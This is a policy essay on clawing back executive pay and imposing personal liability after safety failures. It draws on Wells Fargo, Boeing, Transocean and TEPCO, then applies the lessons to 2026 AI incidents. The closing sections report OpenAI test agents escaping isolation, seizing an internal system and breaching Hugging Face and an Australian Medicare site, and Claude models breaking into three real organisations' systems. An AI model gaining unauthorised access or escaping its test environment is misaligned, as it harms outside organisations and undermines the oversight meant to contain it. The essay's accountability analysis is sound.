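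The evidence that disciplining workers for injuries discourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that prizes for low injury rates do. In a survey of about a thousand apprentice carpenters by Lipscomb and colleagues (2013), injury reporting was about half as common where workers were disciplined for getting hurt, while prizes made little measurable difference. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a quarter of US manufacturers had safety incentive programmes, but it found only two studies of their effect on reporting, both inconclusive. Several experts nevertheless told the office that rewards for low reported rates discourage reporting.

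In 2014 Korea had a non-fatal injury rate of 0.53%, far below the 2.7% average among rich countries, but the highest death rate in the same comparison, according to *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury*. The low injury rate probably reflects underreporting, because some employers pay injured workers privately and never report the accident. Deaths are harder to hide, so they are a safer measure of the Korean law's effect than injuries. However, China's experience with ceilings on accidental deaths shows that officials can manipulate death counts too.

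Even accurate counts of small accidents can mislead managers about the risk of a large one. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had been reassured by its low rate of personal injuries. But the rate of slips and cuts is a poor guide to whether a tower will overfill with fuel. An AI company could likewise reduce the number of rude or mistaken answers its model gives without knowing whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

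A board could avoid most of these problems by paying managers for work that can be checked, such as completing tests, fixing the faults they reveal and reporting near misses. A rise in reported near misses would count in a manager's favour, or at least not against her. This approach wouldn't reward her for hiding faults or near misses, though it is less satisfying than paying for results because she could complete every task badly.

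### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime addresses the difficulty of proving who was responsible by requiring each senior manager to have a written statement of the areas she answers for. It began with banks in 2016 and spread to most other financial firms in 2019. If the firm breaks a rule in one of her areas, regulators can penalise her only if they prove that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally passed a harsher version that would have required her to prove she had taken those steps, but dropped it before it came into force.

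The reasonable-steps test covers an executive's decisions as well as the result. She can defend herself by showing that she asked the right questions, gave the job to competent people and followed up on warnings. This answers much of the objection that personal liability would drive careful people out of AI companies.

Regulators have used the regime sparingly. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case that most resembles a hasty AI release is TSB's move of customer accounts to a new computer system in April 2018, which failed and locked many customers out. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready.

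Abarca's case shows that a regulator can judge whether an executive should have delayed a complicated technical launch. But the case took five years, and the fine would be trivial to a founder. The regulator pursued the executive in charge of technology, who was easy to connect to the failure. Under a similar AI rule, the head of safety might be the most likely target. A statement of responsibilities should therefore name the chief executive as the person who approves a release over the safety team's objections.

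In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime had improved people's behaviour. The firms were answering their own supervisor, so they may have overstated the benefit, and the survey didn't measure whether fewer things went wrong. Still, a clear statement of duties could plausibly change behaviour even when fines are rare, because a manager who has accepted responsibility for an area in writing can't later say she thought it was someone else's job.

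### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American food and drug law goes further by allowing courts to convict an executive who neither intended nor knew about a violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury had failed to agree on a verdict for the company.

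In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine to John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. When he asked his staff about it, they told him that the manager there was dealing with the problem. The inspectors returned some months later and still found signs of rats. The Court held that prosecutors needed to show only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he hadn't done so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

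His fine of $250 can't have frightened anyone, but the legal duty was clear and an executive couldn't avoid it by staying ignorant. That matches Tsetis's account of how the doctrine made him seek out bad news at his supplement company. No good study shows whether the doctrine has made food or drugs safer. Its rule applied to the whole country at once, so there are no uncovered companies to compare with covered ones, and prosecutors rarely use it.

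Courts have sometimes imposed prison sentences. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, and his son Peter helped run it. After the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, both men pleaded guilty and were sentenced to three months each. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. One of the two judges in the majority relied on the trial court's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent, and suggested that imprisoning someone who was not personally at fault would raise constitutional problems.

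American courts therefore seem willing to convict an executive without proof of fault when the punishment is light. A law that threatened an AI executive with several years in prison would probably have to require at least negligence. A large civil fine in proportion to the executive's gain would face less resistance from the courts.

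## Cases in which executives lost or kept their pay after serious failures

Between September 2016 and April 2017, the board of Wells Fargo took more than $180 million of pay from senior executives because bank employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. In 2011 the drilling company Transocean paid its executives a safety bonus for a year in which one of its rigs exploded and 11 people died. These two companies, along with Boeing and the Japanese utility Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), are useful to study because they left detailed public records of what their leaders knew, earned and lost. They are not a representative sample of corporate failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often executives lose their pay.

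Cases like these can show how a board recovers money and where a recovery stalls, but not how many violations a penalty prevents. If an executive avoids a dangerous shortcut for fear of losing her bonus, there is no scandal to investigate. Statistical comparisons of companies with and without clawbacks are better suited to measuring prevention, despite their weaknesses.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

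For at least 14 years, some Wells Fargo branch employees met the bank's daily sales targets by opening accounts without customers' consent. A consultant to the bank counted about 3.5 million possibly unauthorised accounts from 2009 to 2016, though defence lawyers have criticised such estimates. The count appears in the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020), in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, set out its accusations against five former executives.

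According to the OCC, employees were much more likely to get into trouble for missing a sales target than for cheating. Their managers could see their sales in real time. About 30,000 employees a month showed signs of one kind of cheating, moving a customer's money into a new account and out again so that the account looked used. When monitoring resumed in July 2014, the bank investigated about three of these employees a month, or 1 in 10,000. That rate would deter almost nobody, although some of the 30,000 probably had innocent explanations.

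The OCC alleges that the bank paused this monitoring for about seven months after the Los Angeles Times reported on the cheating in late 2013. The bank could have investigated more people instead, but that would have led to more dismissals and a bigger scandal. The executives thus lowered the chance of detection themselves, as Heyes's work on environmental inspections would predict.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's directors commissioned from a law firm, says that the chief executive, John Stumpf, knew by late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 branch employees a year for cheating. They made up 1% of branch employees, and he took this as a sign that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. In May 2015, after Los Angeles had sued the bank, he wrote "This is not systemic" to a colleague.

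Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, knew more than she told the board. A May 2015 memo to the board's risk committee reported only 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the total across all branches. The directors did not learn the five-year total of about 5,300 until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

The directors who oversaw the investigation had a reason to blame management, since they had also failed to stop the cheating. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called the report only "nominally" independent. It also noted that ISS, a shareholder advisory firm, had advised voting against all four of these directors. In the report, the directors do admit some mistakes by the board, including not pressing Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt declined to be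 interviewed, so her side is missing. The report is probably more reliable on dates and sums than on how much blame each person deserves.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Stumpf forfeits unvested shares | Board, with his agreement | $41 million |
| September 2016 | Tolstedt forfeits unvested shares | Board | $19 million |
| February 2017 | Eight other senior executives lose bonuses and part of their share awards | Board | $32 million |
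| April 2017 | Tolstedt loses her share options | Board | $47 million |
| April 2017 | Stumpf has to return pay he received in March 2016 | Board | $28 million |
| January 2020 | Stumpf pays a personal fine | OCC | $17.5 million |
| March 2023 | Tolstedt pays a personal fine | OCC | $17 million |

The board cancelled the first $60 million in shares 17 days after the bank's settlements became public and five days after senators questioned Stumpf on television. It could act that quickly because the shares hadn't vested. Tolstedt's options were harder to cancel because she had left her job in July 2016 under an agreed retirement. The board later decided that it had had good reason to dismiss her, which cancelled the options under their terms.

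In all, the board took about $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt, according to Wells Fargo (2017). Only $28 million, about a fifth of the total, was money that one of them had already received. The rest came from malus and from cancelling options that Tolstedt hadn't exercised. Even one of the largest recoveries in corporate history therefore consisted mainly of pay that the company still controlled.

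The executives kept much of their earlier pay because the cheating took so long to detect. It went back to at least 2002, and in 2004 the bank's own investigators had blamed it on employees' fear of losing their jobs. But the clawback went back only as far as the shares Stumpf received in March 2016 under a 2013 award, so he kept what the bank had paid him before that.

Wells Fargo stopped setting sales targets for branch employees in October 2016 and introduced a bonus plan based on customer service in January 2017. It also began emailing customers whenever an employee opened an account in their name, so they could catch false ones. About 4,100 risk staff moved from the bank's separate businesses into a central department. Until then, the risk officer for the branches had reported to Tolstedt, whose decisions she was supposed to challenge. An AI company would create the same problem if its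 head of safety reported to the executive in charge of releasing products.

Regulators and Congress probably did more to bring about these reforms than the pay penalties did, since the bank announced the end of sales targets before the board had taken any money from executives. The bank's former head of investigations told the OCC that "it took an act of Congress for the company to change."

### How the regulator's fines shrank

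The OCC took over three years longer than the board to act against individuals. In January 2020 it announced a $17.5 million fine for Stumpf and charges against other executives, and the group faced almost $59 million in fines (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Stumpf settled immediately and accepted a ban from banking. The OCC sought $25 million from Tolstedt, who settled three years later for $17 million and a ban (OCC, 2023). Eight executives eventually paid $43.2 million in total.

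Three others fought the charges and paid little or none of their fines. They were Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the branches, and two senior auditors. An administrative judge, who works within the regulatory system instead of the ordinary courts, recommended fines of $10 million for Russ Anderson and $8.5 million for the auditors. The acting head of the OCC imposed those fines in January 2025, and all three appealed to federal courts. That April, the auditors settled for $100,000 and $50,000 (OCC, 2025). In October, the OCC dropped Russ Anderson's fine and her ban. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) states that it isn't a ruling on whether she did wrong.

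American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* gives several possible reasons for the case's collapse. Russ Anderson's lawyers say it never had merit. The now-retired administrative judge guesses that the OCC expected to lose in federal courts, which have become hostile to agencies' in-house trials. The agency had also changed leadership in July. Executives who settled early paid millions while those who held out paid little, so defence lawyers in future cases may advise their clients to hold out.

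Insurance made it much easier to hold out. American Banker reports that Wells Fargo's corporate insurance paid the three defendants' legal bills, which came to tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million. The insurer may therefore have spent more than twice as much defending these three people as the OCC collected from everyone else. A law that banned insurance only for fines would still let an executive fight for years with someone else's money. But a ban on insuring defence costs would hurt innocent executives, so a faster process would probably be a better remedy.

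Even so, Russ Anderson said that fighting the case overshadowed nine years of her life and that she and her husband feared bankruptcy, because they didn't have even the $5 million that the OCC first asked for. Stumpf could afford to pay more than three times that sum. Wells Fargo had also recovered millions of dollars of her pay, according to an OCC spokesperson, and that penalty remained in place even though the OCC's did not.

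Tolstedt was the only senior executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing an OCC examination and received three years' probation, six months' home confinement and a $100,000 fine, according to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*. Prosecutors found it easier to prove that she misled a regulator than that she was responsible for millions of false accounts. The same would probably be true at an AI company, where prosecutors could have a much simpler case under a legal duty to report incidents honestly than under a general duty to keep models safe.

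Tolstedt also paid the SEC a $3 million penalty and about $1.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to Compliance Week. Stumpf paid the SEC $2.5 million. The SEC planned to pass these payments on to harmed investors (Krechevsky, 2023, *Former Wells Fargo Senior Exec Settles Fraud Charges With SEC*), whereas the OCC's fines went to the US Treasury. Stumpf and Tolstedt each lost about $89 million in cancelled pay, clawbacks and fines.

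### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing began redesigning the software after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the model until the second. The SEC later accused Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, of assuring the public that the model was safe when he knew the software posed a continuing problem. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge.

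Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. He received no severance and no bonus for that year, and he forfeited stock awards worth $14.6 million. Koenig and Krisher (2020), in *Former Boeing CEO gets $62.2 million but loses some benefits*, also report that he held valuable share options dating from 2013. Fortune (2020) estimated that he lost up to $31 million, because some of the awards would have grown if Boeing had beaten its targets. It estimated that he kept up to $80.7 million, including options.

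On either estimate, he left with more than the $50 million that Boeing had set aside to compensate the victims' families, though families could also sue. He forfeited only unvested shares and kept his pension, his deferred pay and all his vested shares, so the board used malus but not clawback.

Boeing dismissed Kevin McAllister, the head of its commercial aircraft division, two months before Muilenburg and paid him $14.75 million in severance, slightly more than the stock awards Muilenburg lost. As You Sow's *Boeing* notes that the company had earlier justified McAllister's pay partly by his success in moving 737 production to the MAX while delivering planes faster. Boeing's proxy statement (the document that tells shareholders about pay and board elections) had a section on holding leaders accountable that didn't mention his severance.

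Boeing also gave its next chief executive, David Calhoun, an incentive to hurry by offering him $7 million of stock for returning the MAX to service, HeraldNet reported in 2021. Aviation regulators had to approve the plane's return, which limited the danger of rushing, but an AI company usually needs no such approval before it releases a model. Calhoun never received the stock because the award also depended on a different aircraft, the 777X, which was late. He lost about half as much for that delay as Muilenburg forfeited after two crashes.

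Pension funds sued Boeing's directors and executives for failing to oversee safety. The parties settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. As in most of the shareholder lawsuits that Black and his co-authors studied, the directors themselves paid nothing.

Boeing later revised its clawback policy to let the board recover incentive pay from an executive who breaks a law or company rule in a way that compromises product safety, or who negligently supervises someone who does. The violation must have had, or be reasonably likely to have, a serious effect on the company, its customers or the public. The board can recover pay even if the company's accounts were correct and nobody was hurt. A frontier AI developer could copy this clause almost word for word. Its main weakness is that the board decides whether to use it.

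In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, gave up his 2023 bonus, worth about $2.8 million, but his total pay for the year was still about $33 million. Boeing then changed the annual bonus plan in its commercial aircraft division so that safety and quality determined 60% of the bonus. Financial results had previously determined 75%. The new plan gives staff a stronger reason to care about defects, but it came five years after the two fatal MAX crashes, and Boeing's need for it suggests that a strict clawback policy alone had not changed enough.

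In 2020, Boeing shareholders voted down a proposal that would have required senior executives to keep much of their stock until retirement age. A rule like that would have left more of Muilenburg's wealth exposed to a fall in the share price.

### Transocean's bonuses for a fatal year

The Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. According to the Portland Press Herald, a presidential commission blamed a series of decisions by Transocean, BP and the contractor Halliburton that saved time or money and created unacceptable risk. The commission also found that Transocean had survived a similar loss of well control in the North Sea four months earlier but hadn't properly passed the lessons on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

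Transocean nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 was the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and had to defend the claim in letters to the SEC. *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean* (Gilbert and Tracy, 2011) reports that safety counted for a quarter of executives' cash bonus, and that they received two-thirds of the target for that part. Their safety payout in the year of the explosion was therefore about 17% of their total target bonus.

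The formula used two measures, one for the number of accidents and one for how serious they might have been. Transocean counted accidents per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees do in a year. A company with 18,000 such employees and 139 accidents would have a rate of 0.77. If an explosion then killed 11 people, the count would rise to 150 and the rate to 0.83. Deep cuts to 11 employees would raise the rate by the same amount, and preventing 11 minor injuries on other rigs would bring it back to 0.77.

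The measure of severity should have corrected for this, but Transocean averaged it over about 130 other rigs. SEC staff repeatedly asked how the Deepwater Horizon's score compared with those of the other rigs. In the autumn of 2011 they were still asking the company to publish the answer alongside its history of deaths (Transocean reproduces their comments). The company eventually amended the pay section of its annual report. The SEC could demand a better explanation of the bonuses but couldn't make the executives repay them, because there was nothing wrong with the accounts.

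The board could have ignored the formula, as it had a year earlier. In 2009 Transocean had its best accident rate yet, 0.77, but four employees died. The board withheld all executive bonuses "to underscore the company's commitment to safety", according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The next year it paid bonuses after 11 deaths, and the company said it wanted to recognise executives' efforts to improve its safety record. Its lawyers may also have worried that withholding the bonuses would look like an admission of fault, because the Justice Department was investigating the explosion.

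The public reaction led the executives to give up pay that the board had let them keep. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the announcement the corporate public relations blunder of the year and described the apology that followed as empty. Within days, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses, about $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

Even a repeat of the 2009 decision would have cost the chief executive, Steve Newman, only $374,062. That was 6% of his $5.8 million pay package for 2010, which included a 34% rise in salary, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). He had received about $3.9 million of shares and options in March 2010, a month before the explosion. Transocean's share price roughly halved over the next few weeks, so for a time he had lost far more on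 these awards than the board could have taken from his bonus. A year later, the share price had largely recovered, reversing much of that loss.

An AI company that tied bonuses to the average number of harmful answers per million would repeat Transocean's mistake. A better contract would automatically cancel the safety bonus after any incident above a certain severity, so that directors wouldn't have to decide whether to withhold it during a lawsuit.

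### Tokyo Electric Power and the 13-trillion-yen award

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. A government earthquake assessment in 2002 had indicated that a tsunami could reach 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to estimate how high the water could rise at the plant, and presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. Instead of ordering new defences, he asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further.

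Forty-eight shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO. Fortune (2022) reported that in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto and three other former leaders to pay 13.32 trillion yen, then worth $97 billion, because they hadn't prepared the plant properly for a tsunami. The award was probably the largest in a civil case in Japanese history, according to TerraDaily's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

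The four men were judgment-proof, like the AI companies in Friedman's argument, and nobody expected them to pay the award. If each had earned 100 million yen (roughly $700,000) every year for 40 years and saved all of it, together they would have had 16 billion yen, about 0.1% of the award.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award. It ruled that the executives couldn't have foreseen such a large tsunami, and that the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would take the case to the Supreme Court. In March, that court had upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive on criminal charges, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. The case against the former chairman had ended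 with his death.

It took 11 years for a civil court to order the executives to pay, and three years later another civil court decided that they owed nothing. The two courts disagreed about how seriously the executives should have taken an uncertain warning of a rare disaster. Courts could disagree in the same way about warnings from an AI company's safety team.

A more specific duty would make the outcome easier to predict. The law could require a company to respond in writing within 60 days to any internal estimate of risk above a certain level, and either reduce the risk or explain to a regulator why it won't. A court could then decide whether Muto's counterpart at an AI company had complied, without judging what she could have foreseen. The penalty for missing the deadline could be a few million dollars, which she could pay. The shareholders' case against TEPCO fits this approach, because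 they argued that executives could have prevented the meltdowns with simple precautions such as moving emergency power to higher ground.

### Losses compared with earnings

The pay totals below come from the companies' proxy statements and other disclosures, and those for Wells Fargo are rounded.

| Executive | Reported pay | Pay cancelled or recovered | Fines and similar payments | Total loss as a share of reported pay |
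|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumpf, Wells Fargo | About $100 million (2011–2015) | $69 million | $20 million | About 90% |
| Tolstedt, Wells Fargo | About $45 million (2011–2015) | $67 million | $22 million | About 200% |
| Muilenburg, Boeing | $56 million (2017–2019) | $14.6 million | $1 million | 28% |
| Newman, Transocean | $5.8 million (2010) | None by the board | None | 0%, before his donation |
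| Four TEPCO executives | Small compared with the award | None under the lawsuit | 13.32 trillion yen ordered, then cancelled | 0% so far from the lawsuit |

The percentages are approximate because companies report share awards at their value on the day of the grant, while the losses reflect the share price years later, so Tolstedt could lose more than she had officially earned. The percentages also depend on the period counted. Tolstedt ran the branches for nine years, and if she earned about $9 million a year, she lost slightly more than her total pay for that period. Stumpf was chief executive for just as long and, if his yearly pay was also steady, he lost about half of his total.

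Stumpf stood to gain from high sales through his shares as well as his pay. At the Senate hearing in September 2016, Elizabeth Warren calculated that his approximately 6.75 million Wells Fargo shares had gained more than $200 million in value while the bank was promoting its sales record. Most of that gain probably came from the recovery of bank shares after the financial crisis, so the figure greatly overstates what he made from the false accounts.

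If the false accounts raised the share price by 1%, Stumpf's holding would have gained $3.4 million at about $50 a share. By Becker's formula, a loss of $89 million would have deterred him if he thought the chance of it was above 4%. If the whole high-pressure sales model was worth 10% of the share price, he would have gained $34 million, and the chance would have had to exceed 38%. Before 2016 he had little reason to think the chance was even 4%, because no large American bank had taken back so much of a chief executive's pay. His emails also suggest that he didn't believe the bank had a serious problem, and a penalty can influence someone like that only by giving him a reason to check.

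The founder with $2 billion of shares would gain $20 million from a 1% rise in the share price, and the chance of losing the same $89 million would have to exceed 22% to outweigh that gain. If breaking the rules raised the price by 10%, she would gain $200 million and still be $111 million ahead after paying the largest penalty in the table.

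## How a safety clawback would apply to the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that AI agents they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' computers. None of these incidents caused errors in either company's financial statements, so Rule 10D-1 would not have applied even if the two companies had been listed. If their executives had contracts like Boeing's, which let the board take back pay after a serious safety violation, the outcome would depend on what triggered the clause. A clause triggered by harm would cover all three incidents described here. One triggered by late reporting would cover only the breach of an Australian government website. One triggered by breaking a published safety rule might not cover any of them, because the companies' own reports describe weak checks and unclear procedures more than broken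 rules.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, and it says it had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

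Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. It says it connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. If that is right, OpenAI was slow to notice the breach but reported it promptly once it did.

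It is harder to say whether anyone broke a written rule. OpenAI had a response plan for safety incidents before the breach. Afterward, it decided to add severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, and to clarify who can stop a test. The on-call team in June may therefore have had no rule requiring them to stop the test.

It is also unclear whose pay the board should cut. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Staff who spoke anonymously told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions,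 and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Even if that is accurate, Brockman and Stuckey may not have approved this particular test. A written statement of responsibilities, like the ones British bank managers have, would have given the board a much clearer answer.

The board would at least have had money to withhold. The attack happened and came to light in July, so a year-end bonus for 2026 would still have been unpaid. OpenAI is privately held and doesn't have to publish its executives' pay as a listed company does, so outsiders can't easily tell how large that bonus would have been.

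A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and could decide on a penalty. The Foundation controls the company, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Those directors would be judging executives they work with, at a company whose investors they also serve.

Outsiders could help establish the facts. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was an attempt to understand what the agents did. An investigation meant to support a pay penalty would also have to find out what managers knew and who approved the restart on 7 July.

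### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests.

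Anthropic was slow to discover the breaches but quick to report them. It began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. On Monday it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic admits that nobody had properly checked the internet connections before the tests began, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. It does not describe either failure as a breach of its published safety policy. If a contract had required a named executive to certify that each test was sealed off, the open connection would have been a clear violation.

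Anthropic doesn't name anyone responsible, and says its response is consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, engineers explain what went wrong without fear of punishment, so that the company can fix the cause. A clawback could undermine this, even if the company promised never to use engineers' statements against them and penalized only the executive who failed to require proper checks. Some engineers would still hesitate to describe a mistake that might cost their boss millions.

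Anthropic is better equipped than most companies to decide on a penalty. Its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is a founder of Anthropic, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the company's directors.

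### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, at least 29 days later. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

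OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter.

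Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to come up with a standard for its "voluntary actions", which suggests that it had no fixed deadline for reporting. Australia was still considering whether to require such reports, and whether the hack had broken any existing law. The hearing also didn't establish who had decided to wait. Kwon answered for the company, but he may not have made the decision.

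OpenAI has since become much faster at reporting incidents. By the time of the hearing, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It improved without any known pay penalty. The improvement probably came from public embarrassment, new monitoring and a new policy of reporting incidents before the company fully understands them.

### Whether anyone lost pay

A search of news reports found no OpenAI executive who lost pay over these incidents. This is weak evidence that none did, because a private company can cut a bonus without announcing it. Anthropic's account of its own breaches doesn't mention a penalty for anyone.

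Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July, but this can't have been a punishment for the breach. Wired reported his departure on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises the Wired report.

Three less senior employees who worked on safety lost their jobs around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The known job losses were among people who worked on safety, and no executive is known to have paid anything.

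### Three possible triggers

The table shows how each trigger would have applied, assuming a seven-day deadline for telling the victim.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: an agent breaks into an outside system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company breaks its published safety rules | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company reports the breach late | No, same day | No, three days | Yes, at least 29 days |

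The harm trigger covers the most incidents, but partly by luck. Anthropic's models caused a breach in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website. If Irregular had picked a different name, an equally careless executive would have kept her pay. The result would also depend on how the contract defined harm. If it required serious damage, the Medicare breach probably wouldn't count.

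Executives could respond to a harm trigger by testing less. The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during tests meant to show how dangerous the models were. Without those tests, an executive would have been less likely to lose her bonus, but the company would have known less about what it was about to release.

Executives could also avoid looking for past breaches. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare hack if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Suppose a breach has already happened and an executive will lose $8 million if anyone finds it. If her company searches its records, it has a 50% chance of finding the breach, so her expected loss is $4 million. If it doesn't search, the victim has a 5% chance of finding the breach, and her expected loss is $400,000.

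To remove her reason to avoid the search, the board would have to charge her no more than $800,000 for a breach that the company finds and reports itself (50% of $800,000 is $400,000). That 90% discount would look very lenient after a serious breach. The alternative is to make the search compulsory. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing for its review in the autumn, so an executive would have a financial reason to cut the review short even without a clawback.

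A penalty for breaking a safety rule can apply before any harm occurs if the rule is specific. A company could require staff to stop any test in which an agent gains unauthorised internet access until a named executive approves a restart in writing. This rule would have applied at OpenAI in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In July the board would have known who had approved the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and a rule like this would have made ignoring them costly for an executive.

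A company's obvious response to a clawback would be to write vague safety rules. A promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards" sounds responsible and is almost impossible to break. California can already fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer such language. A personal penalty would give its executives the same reason.

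The late-reporting trigger is the easiest to apply because it depends mainly on two dates, though even these can be disputed. Under a 72-hour deadline, Anthropic would have been late if the clock started on Thursday, when it first saw signs of a breach, and roughly on time if it started on Friday, when it had confirmed all three breaches. If the clock starts only at confirmation, an executive can delay it by asking for more analysis. In Pyzoha's experiment, finance executives with more money at stake were more likely to dispute an error. A better starting point is the first written record of a suspected breach, although this would produce some false alarms. The contract should also specify who has to receive the report, because an email to a public tip line shouldn't count.

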